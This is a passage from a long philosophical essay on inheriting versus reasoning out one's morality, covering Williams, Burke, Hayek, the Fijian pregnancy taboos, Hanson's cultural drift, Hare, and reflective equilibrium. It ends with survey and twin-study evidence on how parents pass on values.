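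### How reflection can destroy moral knowledge

Sidgwick admitted that he had no argument to convert an egoist, and Bernard Williams thought nobody should have expected one. Moore (2003) explains in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* that, for Williams, no amount of argument can make a person care about other people's welfare. Such a person needs something that enlarges their emotions, most likely a suitable upbringing.

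Williams also argued, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), that people can lose moral knowledge by reflecting on it. His argument concerns what he called thick ethical concepts, such as infidelity, cowardice and chastity. These concepts describe and evaluate at once. To accuse a man of infidelity is to condemn him, but it is also to say something that turns out to be wrong if he never broke any agreement. The argument runs as follows:

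1. In a society that reflects very little on its way of life, people apply thick concepts correctly and for the right sort of reason, so some of their moral judgements are knowledge.
2. To use a thick concept, and not merely describe how others use it, a person must share the outlook that gives the concept its point.
3. Reflection, for instance on history or human nature, may show that some of the beliefs behind that outlook are false.
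4. People then lose the outlook and stop using the concept, so they can no longer make the judgements that they used to make.
5. They can still see, as a historian might, that those judgements were knowledge.
6. They cannot recover the knowledge as long as they keep in mind why they gave it up.

Williams's own example is chastity. A villager two hundred years ago might have known that her neighbour was chaste. Many people today understand what she meant and what evidence she had, but they would not call the neighbour chaste themselves because they no longer think in those terms.

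Moore uses a comparison to explain the odd-sounding idea that someone can recognise a piece of knowledge she is unable to share. In 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't truly say so ourselves, because we live at a later time. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because we still have the concepts needed to say that nobody has walked on the moon, whereas people who give up a thick concept stop using it altogether.

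Many philosophers reject the argument, and Moore lists Simon Blackburn, John McDowell and Hilary Putnam among the dissenters. One objection splits thick concepts into a description and an evaluation. On R. M. Hare's view, calling someone a coward describes that person's attitude to danger and adds disapproval. If so, people who give up the concept lose only the disapproval and can still state the facts in neutral words. Williams denied that any neutral word picks out the same people, because nobody could know which cases to group together without grasping why cowardice matters. Moore defends Williams on this point but is sceptical about step 6.

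Even if Williams is right, the loss may be worth it. If people once admired chastity partly because they believed falsehoods about women, it is hard to regret that those who learned better can no longer sincerely apply the word. Williams did not recommend ignorance, either, and he thought modern societies could not choose to become unreflective again. His argument is a reason not to assume that reflection only adds to what people know, but it doesn't show which concepts they should protect from reflection.

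### Customs as tested information

In his *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke wrote that each person's private stock of reason is small, and that people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". He defended what he called prejudice, meaning settled opinions that people hold without working them out. He praised philosophers who looked for the wisdom hidden in a common prejudice before trying to get rid of it.

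Burke did not explain in any detail how the wisdom got there. Hayek tried to, most fully in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). Together their argument is roughly this:

1. Groups follow different norms, and norms vary further as people make mistakes or try something new.
2. Groups with better norms last longer, grow faster or attract imitators, so their norms spread.
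3. Norms that have lasted a long time therefore reflect the experience of many people in many circumstances.
4. No individual can reconstruct that experience, so a person who rejects a norm because she can't see the point of it will often make a mistake.

Hayek's main examples were the rules about property, contracts and honest dealing that allow strangers to trade. He thought nobody had designed these rules for that purpose, and that most people who followed them had no idea what the rules achieved.

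Mill accepted that customs are evidence of what other people have learned, but he disagreed with Hayek about what to do when one can't find a reason for a custom. Hayek thought failing to find one showed very little, because there might be a reason that nobody knows.

The cooking of maize supports the case for trusting inherited customs. Native American peoples cooked it with ash, lime or lye, which frees the niacin in the grain. People who live mainly on maize and skip this step tend to get pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency. Many Europeans got it after they brought the crop home without adopting the cooking method. A cook who asked what the ash was for would have learned only that her mother had always used it. If she had concluded that it did nothing and stopped using it, she might have made her family ill.

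Oakeshott disliked Hayek's defense of custom. Cheung (2014), in *The Critique of Rationalism and the Defense of Individuality*, quotes Oakeshott's description of one of Hayek's books as "a plan to resist all planning". Oakeshott allowed that this might be preferable to central planning, but thought both came from the same way of doing politics. Hayek judged customs by their long-term effects. That standard is itself a principle, and someone who accepts it has started to judge her inherited customs from outside. Hayek's argument does have the advantage that people can test it.

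### Food taboos in Fiji

Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, tested something close to it in three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The villagers get most of their protein from reef fish, some of which carry ciguatera, a toxin that builds up along the food chain and reaches dangerous levels in large predators. It can harm a foetus and pass to a baby in breast milk. Of 60 randomly chosen adults, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once. The acute symptoms lasted about a week on average, and others continued for about a month.

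Custom forbids pregnant and breastfeeding women to eat certain sea animals. People who break a taboo expect social or supernatural penalties, so this is more than dietary advice. *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to the study, reports that villagers thought the community would be angry with a woman who broke one. The researchers asked mothers about 17 foods. More than 87% said that a pregnant woman must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, the foods on the list most likely to be toxic. Hardly anyone said the same of yams, cassava or fruit. Moray eel and turtle are prized at other times, so women who follow the custom give up food they value.

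The researchers then interviewed 75 women about their 269 pregnancies and calculated how often they had had fish poisoning at different times of life:

| Period | Poisonings per woman per year |
|---|---|
| Neither pregnant nor breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Whole of pregnancy | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

Many women feel too sick to eat any fish in the first months of pregnancy, so the last 28 weeks are a better measure of the taboos' effect. The rate in those weeks was about 30% lower than at other times, and during breastfeeding it was about 60% lower.

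Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that these figures don't prove the taboos prevented poisonings. The figures rely on women's memories, and nearly all the women kept the main taboos, so there was no group of taboo-breakers for comparison. Women also relax the taboos on shark and turtle while breastfeeding, yet that is when they had the fewest poisonings, so something else probably helped. Still, the taboos cover the right animals, and the women reported craving fish while breastfeeding, so they probably hadn't simply lost interest in it.

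How women learned the taboos matters as much for Hayek's argument. Fewer than 5% of the 44 women the researchers asked said they had learned anything about the taboos from experience. Most had learned from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third mentioned other elders, and almost a quarter mentioned "wise women", older women known for their knowledge of childbirth and medicinal plants. Villagers largely agreed on who the wise women were. One woman received 60 nominations, and 111 people received none.

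Henrich and Henrich argue that the wise women are essential. If daughters copied only their mothers, each generation would add a few mistakes, and unless those mistakes seriously harmed survival, the taboos would gradually stop matching the dangerous fish. It can be enough for a few women to check what they learned at home against what the most respected women in the village teach. The evidence therefore supports starting with what one's parents taught and correcting it by learning from people who seem to know better, rather than simply doing as one's parents did.

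The villagers also had taboos that protected nobody. Between about 13% and 37% of the women said that a pregnant woman should avoid octopus, freshwater eel, meat or certain other foods. Freshwater eels are harmless but look like morays, and women who had received unclear advice probably extended the moray taboo to them. People may have distrusted octopus because it is hard to classify. Of 140 adults asked about squid and octopus, 44% said they were a kind of fish and 39% said they were some other kind of animal. In these villages, the useful taboos were the ones nearly everyone agreed on.

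### Survival and rightness

Customs elsewhere fit the argument less well. In fishing households in Indonesia's Komodo District, mothers keep fish from their infants because they believe it causes allergies or stomach upsets. According to *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children*, 32% of mothers ate fish in the wet season when their child did not, although fish is one of the most nutritious foods available. Women pass these taboos to their daughters, and people say that a woman who breaks them is disobeying her mother. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* describes women in South Africa's Eastern Cape who avoid fish, potatoes and peaches during pregnancy. Nobody has established that these foods cause the ringworm and weak immunity that people blame on them. Meyer-Rochow (2009) remarks in *Food taboos* that many taboos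 seem to make no sense when compared across societies.

A defender can fairly say that the Fijian taboos would also have looked senseless before anyone tested the fish. But then Hayek's second premise has to be checked for each custom.

A deeper problem with the premise is that "better" means better at lasting and spreading. Joseph Henrich gives an example in Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution, WEIRD Societies*. Many hunter-gatherer societies reserve certain parts of an animal for certain people, such as older married men, and believe that if anyone else eats them, the whole band will have bad luck in hunting. The belief is false, but it leads people to enforce the rule on each other, so everyone gets some meat. Cultural evolution, the process by which some customs survive or are copied more than others, preserved a useful rule along with a false reason for it.

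A group can last by sharing meat, which most people would approve of. It can also last by keeping its women obedient or taking its neighbours' land, and customs that help it do these things would spread in the same way. Hayek saw this difficulty, and in *The Fatal Conceit* he denied that traditions are good merely because they have survived, observing that cockroaches have survived for a long time too. He argued instead that without the traditions of property and trade, most people now alive could not be fed. This is a serious argument for those traditions, but it depends on the moral premise that it is good for people to be fed, and nobody can derive that premise from the fact that a tradition has survived.

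The gap hardly matters for fish poisoning, because what helps the group survive is also what each woman wants for herself and her baby, but it matters a great deal for rules about who must serve whom.

Some customs have lasted for centuries while plainly harming the people who kept them. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, breaking the bones and leaving many women barely able to walk. The custom began among the elite and spread through the same copying of respected people that keeps the Fijian taboos accurate. The political scientist Gerry Mackie explained in 1996 that once most families expected a bride to have bound feet, parents who left their daughter's feet alone risked making her unmarriageable, so even those who hated the practice went along with it. It collapsed within about a generation once families began to pledge together not to bind their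 daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

Hayek had a partial answer to cases like this. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he preferred moral rules to laws partly because an individual can break a moral rule if she accepts other people's disapproval. Others can then see how she fares, and the rule may change. But a Chinese family that broke the rule would have risked its daughter's future. The argument from survival is therefore much more persuasive for customs that people can abandon without ruining themselves, and a custom may last however much harm it does if everyone who abandons it suffers for it.

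The fourth premise, that no individual can reconstruct what a norm encodes, is true of the cook who uses ash, but researchers working together found out what the ash does. Henrich and Henrich likewise worked out which Fijian taboos are useful and which probably aren't. A pregnant woman who has read their paper could reasonably eat octopus and still avoid moray eel. The premise justifies caution until someone has investigated the norm, and is weaker afterwards. For many moral rules, though, no test is as clear as measuring the toxin in a fish.

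### Which tradition, and how it can change

Someone who decides to follow tradition still has to decide which one. Laursen reports Neil McInnes's objection that Oakeshott's picture of people slowly feeling their way towards a balance fits English history but not Spanish history. McInnes also pointed out that the welfare state, which Oakeshott disliked, grew step by step from Elizabethan poor relief and religious charity, as Oakeshott thought institutions should. Another critic, Neal Wood, asked how tradition can be a standard if it is always changing, and how anyone can tell what belongs to it.

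Burke answered that a tradition can be repaired with its own materials. He thought a state needs some means of change to preserve itself. His model was the revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced the king of England but kept the monarchy, the Church and the law, and used the sound parts of the constitution to repair the broken part. The philosopher Michael Walzer has a similar idea, which he calls the "connected critic". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, such a critic keeps a little distance from her community and judges it by standards its members already accept, as some abolitionists did when they quoted scripture to Christian slaveholders.

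Appealing to a community's own standards is often the best way to persuade its members, but it fails when those standards approve of the wrong being done. Burke did not rely on it alone. When he led the prosecution of Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, he attacked what he called "geographical morality", the idea that an Englishman's duties in India differ from his duties at home. He believed in a moral law that bound everyone, and he respected inherited institutions partly because he thought they usually embodied it.

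MacIntyre thought Burke was too respectful of what is settled, and wrote in *After Virtue* that a tradition which becomes Burkean "is always dying or dead". He saw a living tradition as an argument that continues over generations, partly about what the tradition is for. Sometimes the participants keep running into the same contradictions and, by their own standards, make no progress. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. He says that to resolve it, they must solve the problems that the old ideas could not, explain why those ideas failed, and keep enough of the old ideas that people can recognise the tradition as the same one. His chief example is Thomas Aquinas, who combined Aristotle's philosophy with Augustine's Christianity when many scholars thought the two incompatible.

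If the participants cannot find such a way out, they may discover that a rival tradition explains their failure better than they can. They then have reason, by their own standards, to admit that the rival is superior. This is MacIntyre's reply to the charge of relativism. The reply is good but limited. It shows how someone raised in one tradition could rationally leave it.

But a cruel tradition may never fall into a crisis, because its members may find it coherent and have no problems they want to solve. In the thirteenth century the scholar Che Ruoshui objected that foot-binding made small, innocent children suffer endlessly. He appealed to feelings that any Chinese parent would have understood, yet the custom lasted another six hundred years. Foreign missionaries and Chinese reformers embarrassed by foreign opinion did much to end it. Reform from within is possible, but people who depend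 on it may have to wait a very long time.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has recently revived the argument from survival and drawn an alarming conclusion from it. He divides the sources of people's opinions and habits into three:

- People inherit some from their genes and culture, and mostly leave them unquestioned.
- They consider others, by thinking for themselves and joining in debates.
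- They get the rest by specialising, which means that each person learns one job well and defers to other people about theirs, as a patient defers to a doctor.

Hanson thinks growing specialisation largely made the modern world, but that people refused to apply it to morality. In his account, people mostly inherited their moral views until about 1900. Then, quite suddenly, they began to think that morality should change as fast as everything else, that the young should lead this change, and that everyone should decide for themselves.

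Hanson thinks this is dangerous because it came just as selection between cultures was weakening. There used to be many separate cultures, their norms changed slowly, and war, famine and disease destroyed those whose norms served them badly. Now most of the world is converging on a single culture, few societies die out, and norms change quickly. Changes that would once have failed can accumulate, much as copying mistakes would in Fiji if nobody consulted the wise women. Hanson calls this cultural drift. His main evidence is falling birth rates across the modern world. If the trend continues, he expects population and innovation to decline for several centuries, and groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, to take over what remains.

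Hanson's date of around 1900 for a sudden shift toward people forming their own moral views is doubtful. Mozi and Socrates thought for themselves about morality in the fifth century BC, and Kant was urging the public to do so in 1784. Even if Hanson means ordinary people rather than the few philosophers, they founded one dissenting sect after another in colonial America, and crowds of them helped to overturn the French monarchy. In 1914, after the change that Hanson describes, millions of Europeans went to war much as their countries expected. To show that the shift happened, he would need a way to count how many people formed their own moral views before and after 1900.

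A more basic objection is to Hanson's standard. He judges moral change by whether it is adaptive, meaning whether it helps a culture and its members survive and reproduce. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an online essay, asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace a liberal culture that has stopped having children, selection is working as it should. Hanson replied in the comments that people value things about their culture which its replacement would destroy, just as Romans who liked their way of life had reason to stop Christian culture from replacing it. That worry is reasonable, but it makes survival a means of keeping what we value rather than the test of whether we are right to value it. Hanson also grants that suffering tends to be bad, and he doesn't defend this belief by showing that it helps cultures survive.

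Judging by adaptiveness can also lead to opposite conclusions depending on when one looks. A reader of Caplan's *Hanson-Caplan*, a post introducing a conversation between Hanson and his colleague Bryan Caplan, noticed that Caplan thinks Western culture is winning because it is better, while Hanson predicts that more fertile religious cultures will replace it. People all over the world now copy Western customs, but in three hundred years the descendants of the Amish may outnumber everyone else. Someone could not learn whether women should be free to choose their own careers by finding out which culture has more descendants.

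Even if Hanson is right about drift, his argument gives people little reason to rely on their parents' morality now. If norms have been drifting for more than a century, a child who adopts her parents' views also adopts the effects of that drift. Hanson accepts that it would be very hard to return to inheritance without returning to a poorer and more divided world. He would rather extend specialisation to morality, for example by letting betting markets predict which policies would help a society reach some distant goal, such as a million people living in space. Engineers can specialise because everyone can see whether a bridge stays up, but people who disagree about morality often disagree about what would count as success. Even if a market correctly predicted when a million people would live in space, its prediction would not settle how much people ought to give up to get there.

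## The case for inheriting first and examining afterwards

Most defenders of first principles or of inherited morality also give the other a role. Kant expected people who think for themselves to go on obeying most of the rules around them, and Oakeshott wanted people to reflect critically on their habits. Some philosophers argue that people should first inherit a morality from those who raise them and examine it later, but they disagree about how much authority it keeps once the examination begins.

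Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that anyone who hopes to benefit from lectures on what is noble and just "must have been brought up in good habits". Such lectures start from judgements the student already makes, for instance that it was just to repay a debt or cowardly to abandon a friend, so a student who makes no such judgements has nothing to reason from.

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, explains this using Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who knows that an action is just has the that, and someone who also understands why has the because. Parents teach the that, and philosophy can then add the because. The man in the Myth of Er who chose a tyranny had learned the that without the because.

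Suppose a boy's parents tell him that it is just to share his things, and they make him do it. At first he takes their word for it, but if all goes well he comes to enjoy sharing for its own sake. On Burnyeat's reading of Aristotle, the boy has then learned for himself, through practice, that sharing is just, although he still can't say why. Aristotle lists habituation alongside perception and induction as a way people arrive at first principles, so he would not have thought we must choose between first principles and upbringing.

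Sharing one's last sweet is not obviously enjoyable, though, and Aristotle admitted that brave acts are often painful even for the brave. Shame and fear of punishment, which he also discussed, may teach children more than pleasure does. Worse, practice teaches bad lessons just as well as good ones. A boy whose parents laugh when he mocks foreigners will come to enjoy mocking them. His enjoyment shows that he has absorbed the lesson, but he has discovered something only if the lesson is true.

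### Learning a virtue as one learns a trade

*Intelligent Virtue* (2011), by the philosopher Julia Annas, gives the learner a more active part. Annas compares becoming virtuous with learning a practical skill, which combines "the need to learn and the drive to aspire". It would be foolish to work out how to build a house from scratch, and impossible to work out morality that way, because children start learning it before they can judge their teachers. But an apprentice builder who only copies will lay the same foundations on clay as on rock. To improve, he has to want to know why his teacher does things a certain way. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, thinks this helps explain how habituation can produce more than routine.

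On this account, the girl whose parents made her return a borrowed bicycle on time has not learned much if she has only learned to return bicycles. She needs to see what returning a bicycle has in common with keeping a secret, and she is more likely to see it if she wants to.

Annas's article *Virtue as a Skill* argues that ancient philosophers who compared virtue with a craft had the intellectual side of craft in mind. They expected a craftsman to understand the principles of his craft and to justify what he did. Oakeshott required neither. Critics of Annas object that many experts cannot explain their own skill, and it seems harsh to deny that a reliably kind person is virtuous just because she is inarticulate. Still, a person who can state her reasons can more easily notice that she has inherited a bad one.

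Annas (2015), in *Virtue and Heroism*, considers someone who fears that her ethics only reflects the prejudices of the people who brought her up and wants a theory to tell her what to do instead. Annas remarks that the theory would then play the role that parents play for small children. That is a fair criticism of anyone who wants only instructions, but it doesn't answer the worry about prejudice. To that worry, Annas replies that a mature learner can ask whether the traits she picked up really contribute to a flourishing life or are merely conventional. The comparison with building helps less here, because an apprentice finds out that his master was wrong when the wall falls down, whereas a family can teach its children to despise the neighbours for centuries without any such warning.

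### Hare's two levels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare agreed that children must start with rules they get from other people. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he compared moral education to learning to drive. An instructor cannot give a learner a rule for every situation and would not leave him to discover everything for himself, so a sensible instructor teaches some firm rules and gives the learner plenty of practice in deciding when to modify them.

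Suppose a girl's parents have taught her never to lie. Her friend is hiding from a violent brother, and the brother asks where she is. If the girl decides to lie, then in Hare's view she commits herself to deciding the same way in any relevantly similar case, so she has changed her rule to something like "never lie, except to protect someone from violence". He called this a decision of principle. A child makes her parents' morality her own by making such decisions about the rules they taught her, and eventually about whether to keep those rules at all. Hare did not think she would do better starting without rules. He compared a child in that position to an average boy left alone on a desert island, who would be unlikely to make any major scientific discoveries.

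In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple rules that mostly come from their upbringing. At the critical level, they choose which rules to have and settle conflicts between them. In one of his examples, a father has promised to take his children on a picnic when an old friend from abroad turns up for the afternoon, hoping to see the Oxford colleges. The father grew up believing he should keep promises and look after his friends, but neither rule covers a conflict with the other. He has to think critically, which for Hare meant giving equal weight to the equally strong preferences of everyone affected.

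Hare thought people need firm habits, and should use critical thinking mainly to decide, when they are calm, which habits to keep and teach. In the middle of a decision, people are short of time and information, and they are good at persuading themselves that whatever suits them is for the best. Only a being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, whom Hare called an archangel, could manage with critical thinking alone.

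Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could value a moral commitment for its own sake while also seeing it as a means to an end. Someone who regards her loyalty to her friends as a device for satisfying preferences may not stay loyal for long. Drivers know what traffic lights are for and still stop at a red light on an empty road, but they can do that without the attachment that loyalty to friends requires.

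Hare differs from Aristotle most over what inherited beliefs prove. Discussing abortion in *Essays on Bioethics*, he complained that many philosophers treat their intuitions as a final court of appeal when these are only the result of upbringing. He said the question was "not of what our intuitions are, but of what they ought to be". On this view, the girl's feeling that lying is wrong may be very useful, but it is not evidence that she is right. Justifying a moral belief then depends on the principle behind critical thinking, which Hare tried to derive from the logic of words such as "ought". Few philosophers accept the derivation. Without it, people at the critical level would have trouble choosing between rules unless they relied on some of the judgements they grew up with.

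### Eating meat and needless suffering

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treated people's moral judgements as evidence for principles, but evidence that can turn out to be mistaken. He called the goal reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting principles and particular judgements to each other until they fit. The philosopher Norman Daniels did much to develop this method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

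Suppose a woman named Ruth grew up eating roast chicken every Sunday and believes that eating meat is fine. When she was four, her parents stopped her pulling the cat's tail, and she has believed ever since that it is wrong to cause needless suffering. She would proceed like this:

1. She collects her considered judgements, meaning those she makes confidently when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from either answer.
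2. She looks for principles that would explain these judgements and extend them to new cases. "It is wrong to make any creature suffer without a good enough reason" explains what was wrong with hurting the cat.
3. She looks for conflicts. She learns that the chickens she buys come from crowded sheds where many go lame, and that she would be just as healthy without them. Her principle now implies that she should stop buying them, yet she believes that buying them is fine.
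4. She revises a judgement, a principle or a belief about the facts.
5. She considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what other subjects such as biology and psychology can add. She goes on revising until everything fits.

At the fourth step Ruth has several choices, and none of them is free:

| Belief Ruth could give up | What it would cost her |
|---|---|
| Eating these chickens is fine | She has to change what she eats, and admit that her family has been doing something wrong |
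| Needless suffering is wrong whoever suffers | If only human suffering counts, she needs another explanation of why hurting the cat was wrong |
| The chickens' suffering is needless | If her enjoyment is a good enough reason, people who enjoy dogfights can offer the same excuse |
| The chickens suffer much | She has to reject the evidence about the sheds |
| Her shopping contributes to the suffering | She has to excuse the customers of other cruel businesses, as long as there are plenty of them |

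Giving up her belief about these chickens would probably disrupt Ruth's Sundays the most, but it would require the least change to her other beliefs. She would not have to become a vegetarian, because her principle concerns suffering rather than killing, and she could still buy chickens that had lived well and died painlessly. If she then asks whether it would be all right to raise and painlessly kill a human being for food, she will want a further principle, which may protect chickens too.

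If Ruth stopped after the fourth step and made only small changes, she would reach what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight, 2006) compares this with writing a grammar of the language someone already speaks. Ruth might decide that it is wrong to make people and pets suffer needlessly. This principle matches everything she believed as a child, but it doesn't explain why a cat should count for more than a chicken.

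Rawls and Daniels recommended a wide equilibrium, which requires the fifth step. Ruth might consider Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people crueller to each other. That would let her condemn pulling the cat's tail and go on eating chickens that strangers raised out of her sight. But it would also mean that tormenting an animal is not wrong if it doesn't affect the tormentor's character, and she may find this harder to believe than any conclusion she was trying to avoid.

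Daniels added a safeguard against circular reasoning. The theories Ruth uses to support her principles must draw on something other than the judgements those principles already rest on. If her only reason for adopting the theory that chickens have no feelings worth considering is her belief that eating them is obviously fine, she has used that belief twice, and the theory adds no support.

Read strictly, Rawls's first step would exclude Ruth's judgement that eating chicken is fine, because she likes chicken and so stands to gain from that judgement. It would also exclude most people's views on most of their duties, because doing one's duty usually means giving something up. It seems better to let such judgements in and give them less weight.

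People who inherit a morality often inherit some of what they need to correct it. Both of Ruth's beliefs came from her parents. Karnofsky derived his conclusion about factory farms from a short list of principles, but Ruth can get close to it using only the reason why she had to leave the cat alone.

### Whether the result is only tidier prejudice

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, objects to treating moral judgements as data. A physicist cannot discard an observation without some account of what went wrong, because her theory is supposed to explain what is there. A moral theory is supposed to guide what people do and does not have to explain why they think as they do, so it could conflict with all of their moral judgements and still be the best theory available. For example, Singer notes that people who have stopped believing in Christianity may keep the intuitions about suicide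 and euthanasia that they got from parents and teachers who were Christians or had learned from Christians.

Singer also uses experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, most people think it right to throw a switch that diverts it to a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Greene scanned people's brains while they considered cases of both kinds. Cases that involved harming someone up close produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and the minority who approved of such harm took longer to answer. Singer concludes that people recoil from pushing because their ancestors could kill by pushing but not by throwing switches, and that this difference has no moral importance.

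The evidence from response times is weaker than it looked. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed Greene's data and traced the delay to a few scenarios that hardly anyone approved of. Another weakness in Singer's argument is that he still needs some moral belief to start from. He relies on the claim that one death is a lesser tragedy than five, and he suggests that this is a rational intuition, like Sidgwick's axioms, rather than a product of evolution. He may be right, but he has then examined his intuitions, explained some of them away and kept the rest, which is what people seeking a wide equilibrium are supposed to do.

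Singer anticipated this reply. He doesn't object to a version of the method that lets people reject every ordinary moral belief, but he thinks it is "close to vacuous", because someone who builds a whole morality on one principle could also claim to be following it. T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts most of this charge, but answers that people using the method still may not decide in advance that one class of judgements must prevail or that another cannot count. This restriction distinguishes the method from the approach of Hare, who gave intuitions no weight, and from that of anyone who refuses to question what their parents taught them, but it gives Ruth little help in deciding which belief to change.

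Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a different objection in 2010. They describe a man who is calm, well informed and disinterested, and who is confident that morality requires killing people at random. His judgement passes all of Rawls's tests. If he adjusts his other beliefs to it with perfect care, he will reach an equilibrium but still be wrong to think that he ought to kill anyone. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people must start from judgements that are reasonable to hold, and that coherence can't guarantee that their starting judgements are reasonable.

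Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, reply that people should drop the tests that commitments must pass at the outset and assess doubtful ones while seeking reflective equilibrium. There is good reason to drop at least the test of confidence, which excludes hesitant judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who also feels, hesitantly, that there is something to be said for equality and liberty. If he discards every hesitant judgement, he keeps his prejudices and loses the judgements that might have changed his mind.

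This reply works for the man with mixed beliefs, because he can use some of them to revise others, but it fails for the random killer if none of his other beliefs gives him a reason not to kill. Scanlon allows that someone can seek equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the principles he ends up with. That seems right, but it concedes Kelly and McGrath's main point. Aristotle would have conceded it too, since he thought that a person with no good starting points could not be argued into having them. Most people are better off than the random killer, because parents who pass on a cruel belief have usually taught their children some kindness as well.

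### How much each version lets people revise

Traditionalists and rationalists can both say they favour inheriting moral beliefs first and examining them afterwards, so the description does little to distinguish their views. It is more useful to ask whether an argument could ever overturn an inherited belief, and whether such a belief could ever count against an argument.

Hare was a rationalist by this test. In his view, Ruth could reject any rule she learned as a child, and none of those rules is evidence against the principle she uses to judge them. Yet he would have her change her habits only after careful thought and otherwise follow them firmly, so from day to day she might look like a traditionalist.

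Aristotle allowed much less revision of the basic judgements. Understanding why an action is just can correct a person's idea of what justice requires, but it is meant to complete a good upbringing, not replace one. The danger is that a person may find reasons for a false belief they were raised with. Aristotle grew up in a society that kept slaves, and in the *Politics* he argued that some people are slaves by nature. Annas's learner can go further and decide that something her culture calls a virtue is not one, but she has to judge this using a conception of the good life that she partly learned from the same culture.

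Versions of reflective equilibrium differ widely in how much they would change a person's initial beliefs. A narrow equilibrium leaves nearly all of these beliefs in place, which is why Singer's charge of conservatism fits it well and why Rawls and Daniels did not endorse it. Catherine Elgin gives initial beliefs a weak presumption in their favour, so people need a reason to drop them. Michael DePaul gives them no special standing, and allows that someone might read Marx or Nietzsche and come away with an entirely different morality. Huemer's revisionary intuitionism is close to DePaul's view in practice, because Huemer would discount so many ordinary intuitions.

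Wide equilibrium is the version in which principles and particular beliefs can correct each other. Ruth's principle about suffering can overrule her belief about chicken. Godwin deduces that promises are an evil, but someone who is sure that she should keep her word may take his conclusion as evidence that usefulness is not the whole of justice. Godwin could call that prejudice. Whether he would be right depends on what else supports her belief, which she can examine by comparing it with Ross's, Scanlon's and Rawls's accounts of promising.

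With so much freedom, careful people may reach different conclusions. Rawls admitted that the judgements a person starts with, and even the course her reflection takes, may affect what she concludes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of the cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Ruth might discuss her chickens with a woman who grew up in a Jain family believing that it is wrong to kill any animal for food. Both might now refuse to buy from the sheds, but only Ruth would eat a bird that had lived well.

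Scanlon suggests that people in this position retrace their reasoning to find where they diverged, and then ask who chose better at that point. The two women would probably find that they disagree about whether a painless death harms a chicken. They could then argue about whether chickens have any interest in the future, which is more promising than comparing the meals they grew up with.

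## How much of morality is passed on by parents and society

Ruth could credit her belief about chickens to her parents, who taught her not to hurt the cat, or to her later reasoning. Americans tend to credit both sources. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 132 Religion Spirituality and Non-Religion Survey* (2023), 64% of US adults rated "the way you were raised" as extremely or very important when they decide between right and wrong. More gave that rating to logic and reason (80%) and to not wanting to hurt people (82%), and fewer gave it to religious beliefs (48%).

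Pew's Religious Landscape Study of 2023–24 asked a similar question but did not include upbringing among the items to rate. *Religion and views of right and wrong* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 93% of respondents gave one of the top two ratings to practical experience and common sense, 92% to logic and reason, 75% to scientific information and 53% to religious teachings.

These answers are poor evidence of where people's moral beliefs came from. Respondents could rate every item highly, and in the first survey at least 44% must have given top ratings to both upbringing and logic. Both surveys also asked about making decisions, which usually begins with beliefs a person already has. A woman may use logic to work out whether her promise covers a case nobody foresaw, but neither survey asked how she came to believe that promises matter. Her parents could also have taught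 her common sense and a reluctance to hurt people.

People may also be wrong about what influences them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt cites Nisbett and Wilson in *Are moral foundations heritable?* when he warns that people's theories about how they make moral judgements may be wrong. To learn how much parents pass on, researchers therefore compare people with their relatives.

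### How much children resemble their parents

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with most of their parents. The children and parents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to help those around them or who wants to be in charge, and rated how similar they themselves were to each person. The researchers used these ratings to score eight values, including benevolence, conformity, power and achievement. Not all of these are moral values, and a child who values helping people may still have mistaken beliefs about how to treat them. But benevolence and conformity are close to what many parents mean by raising a good child.

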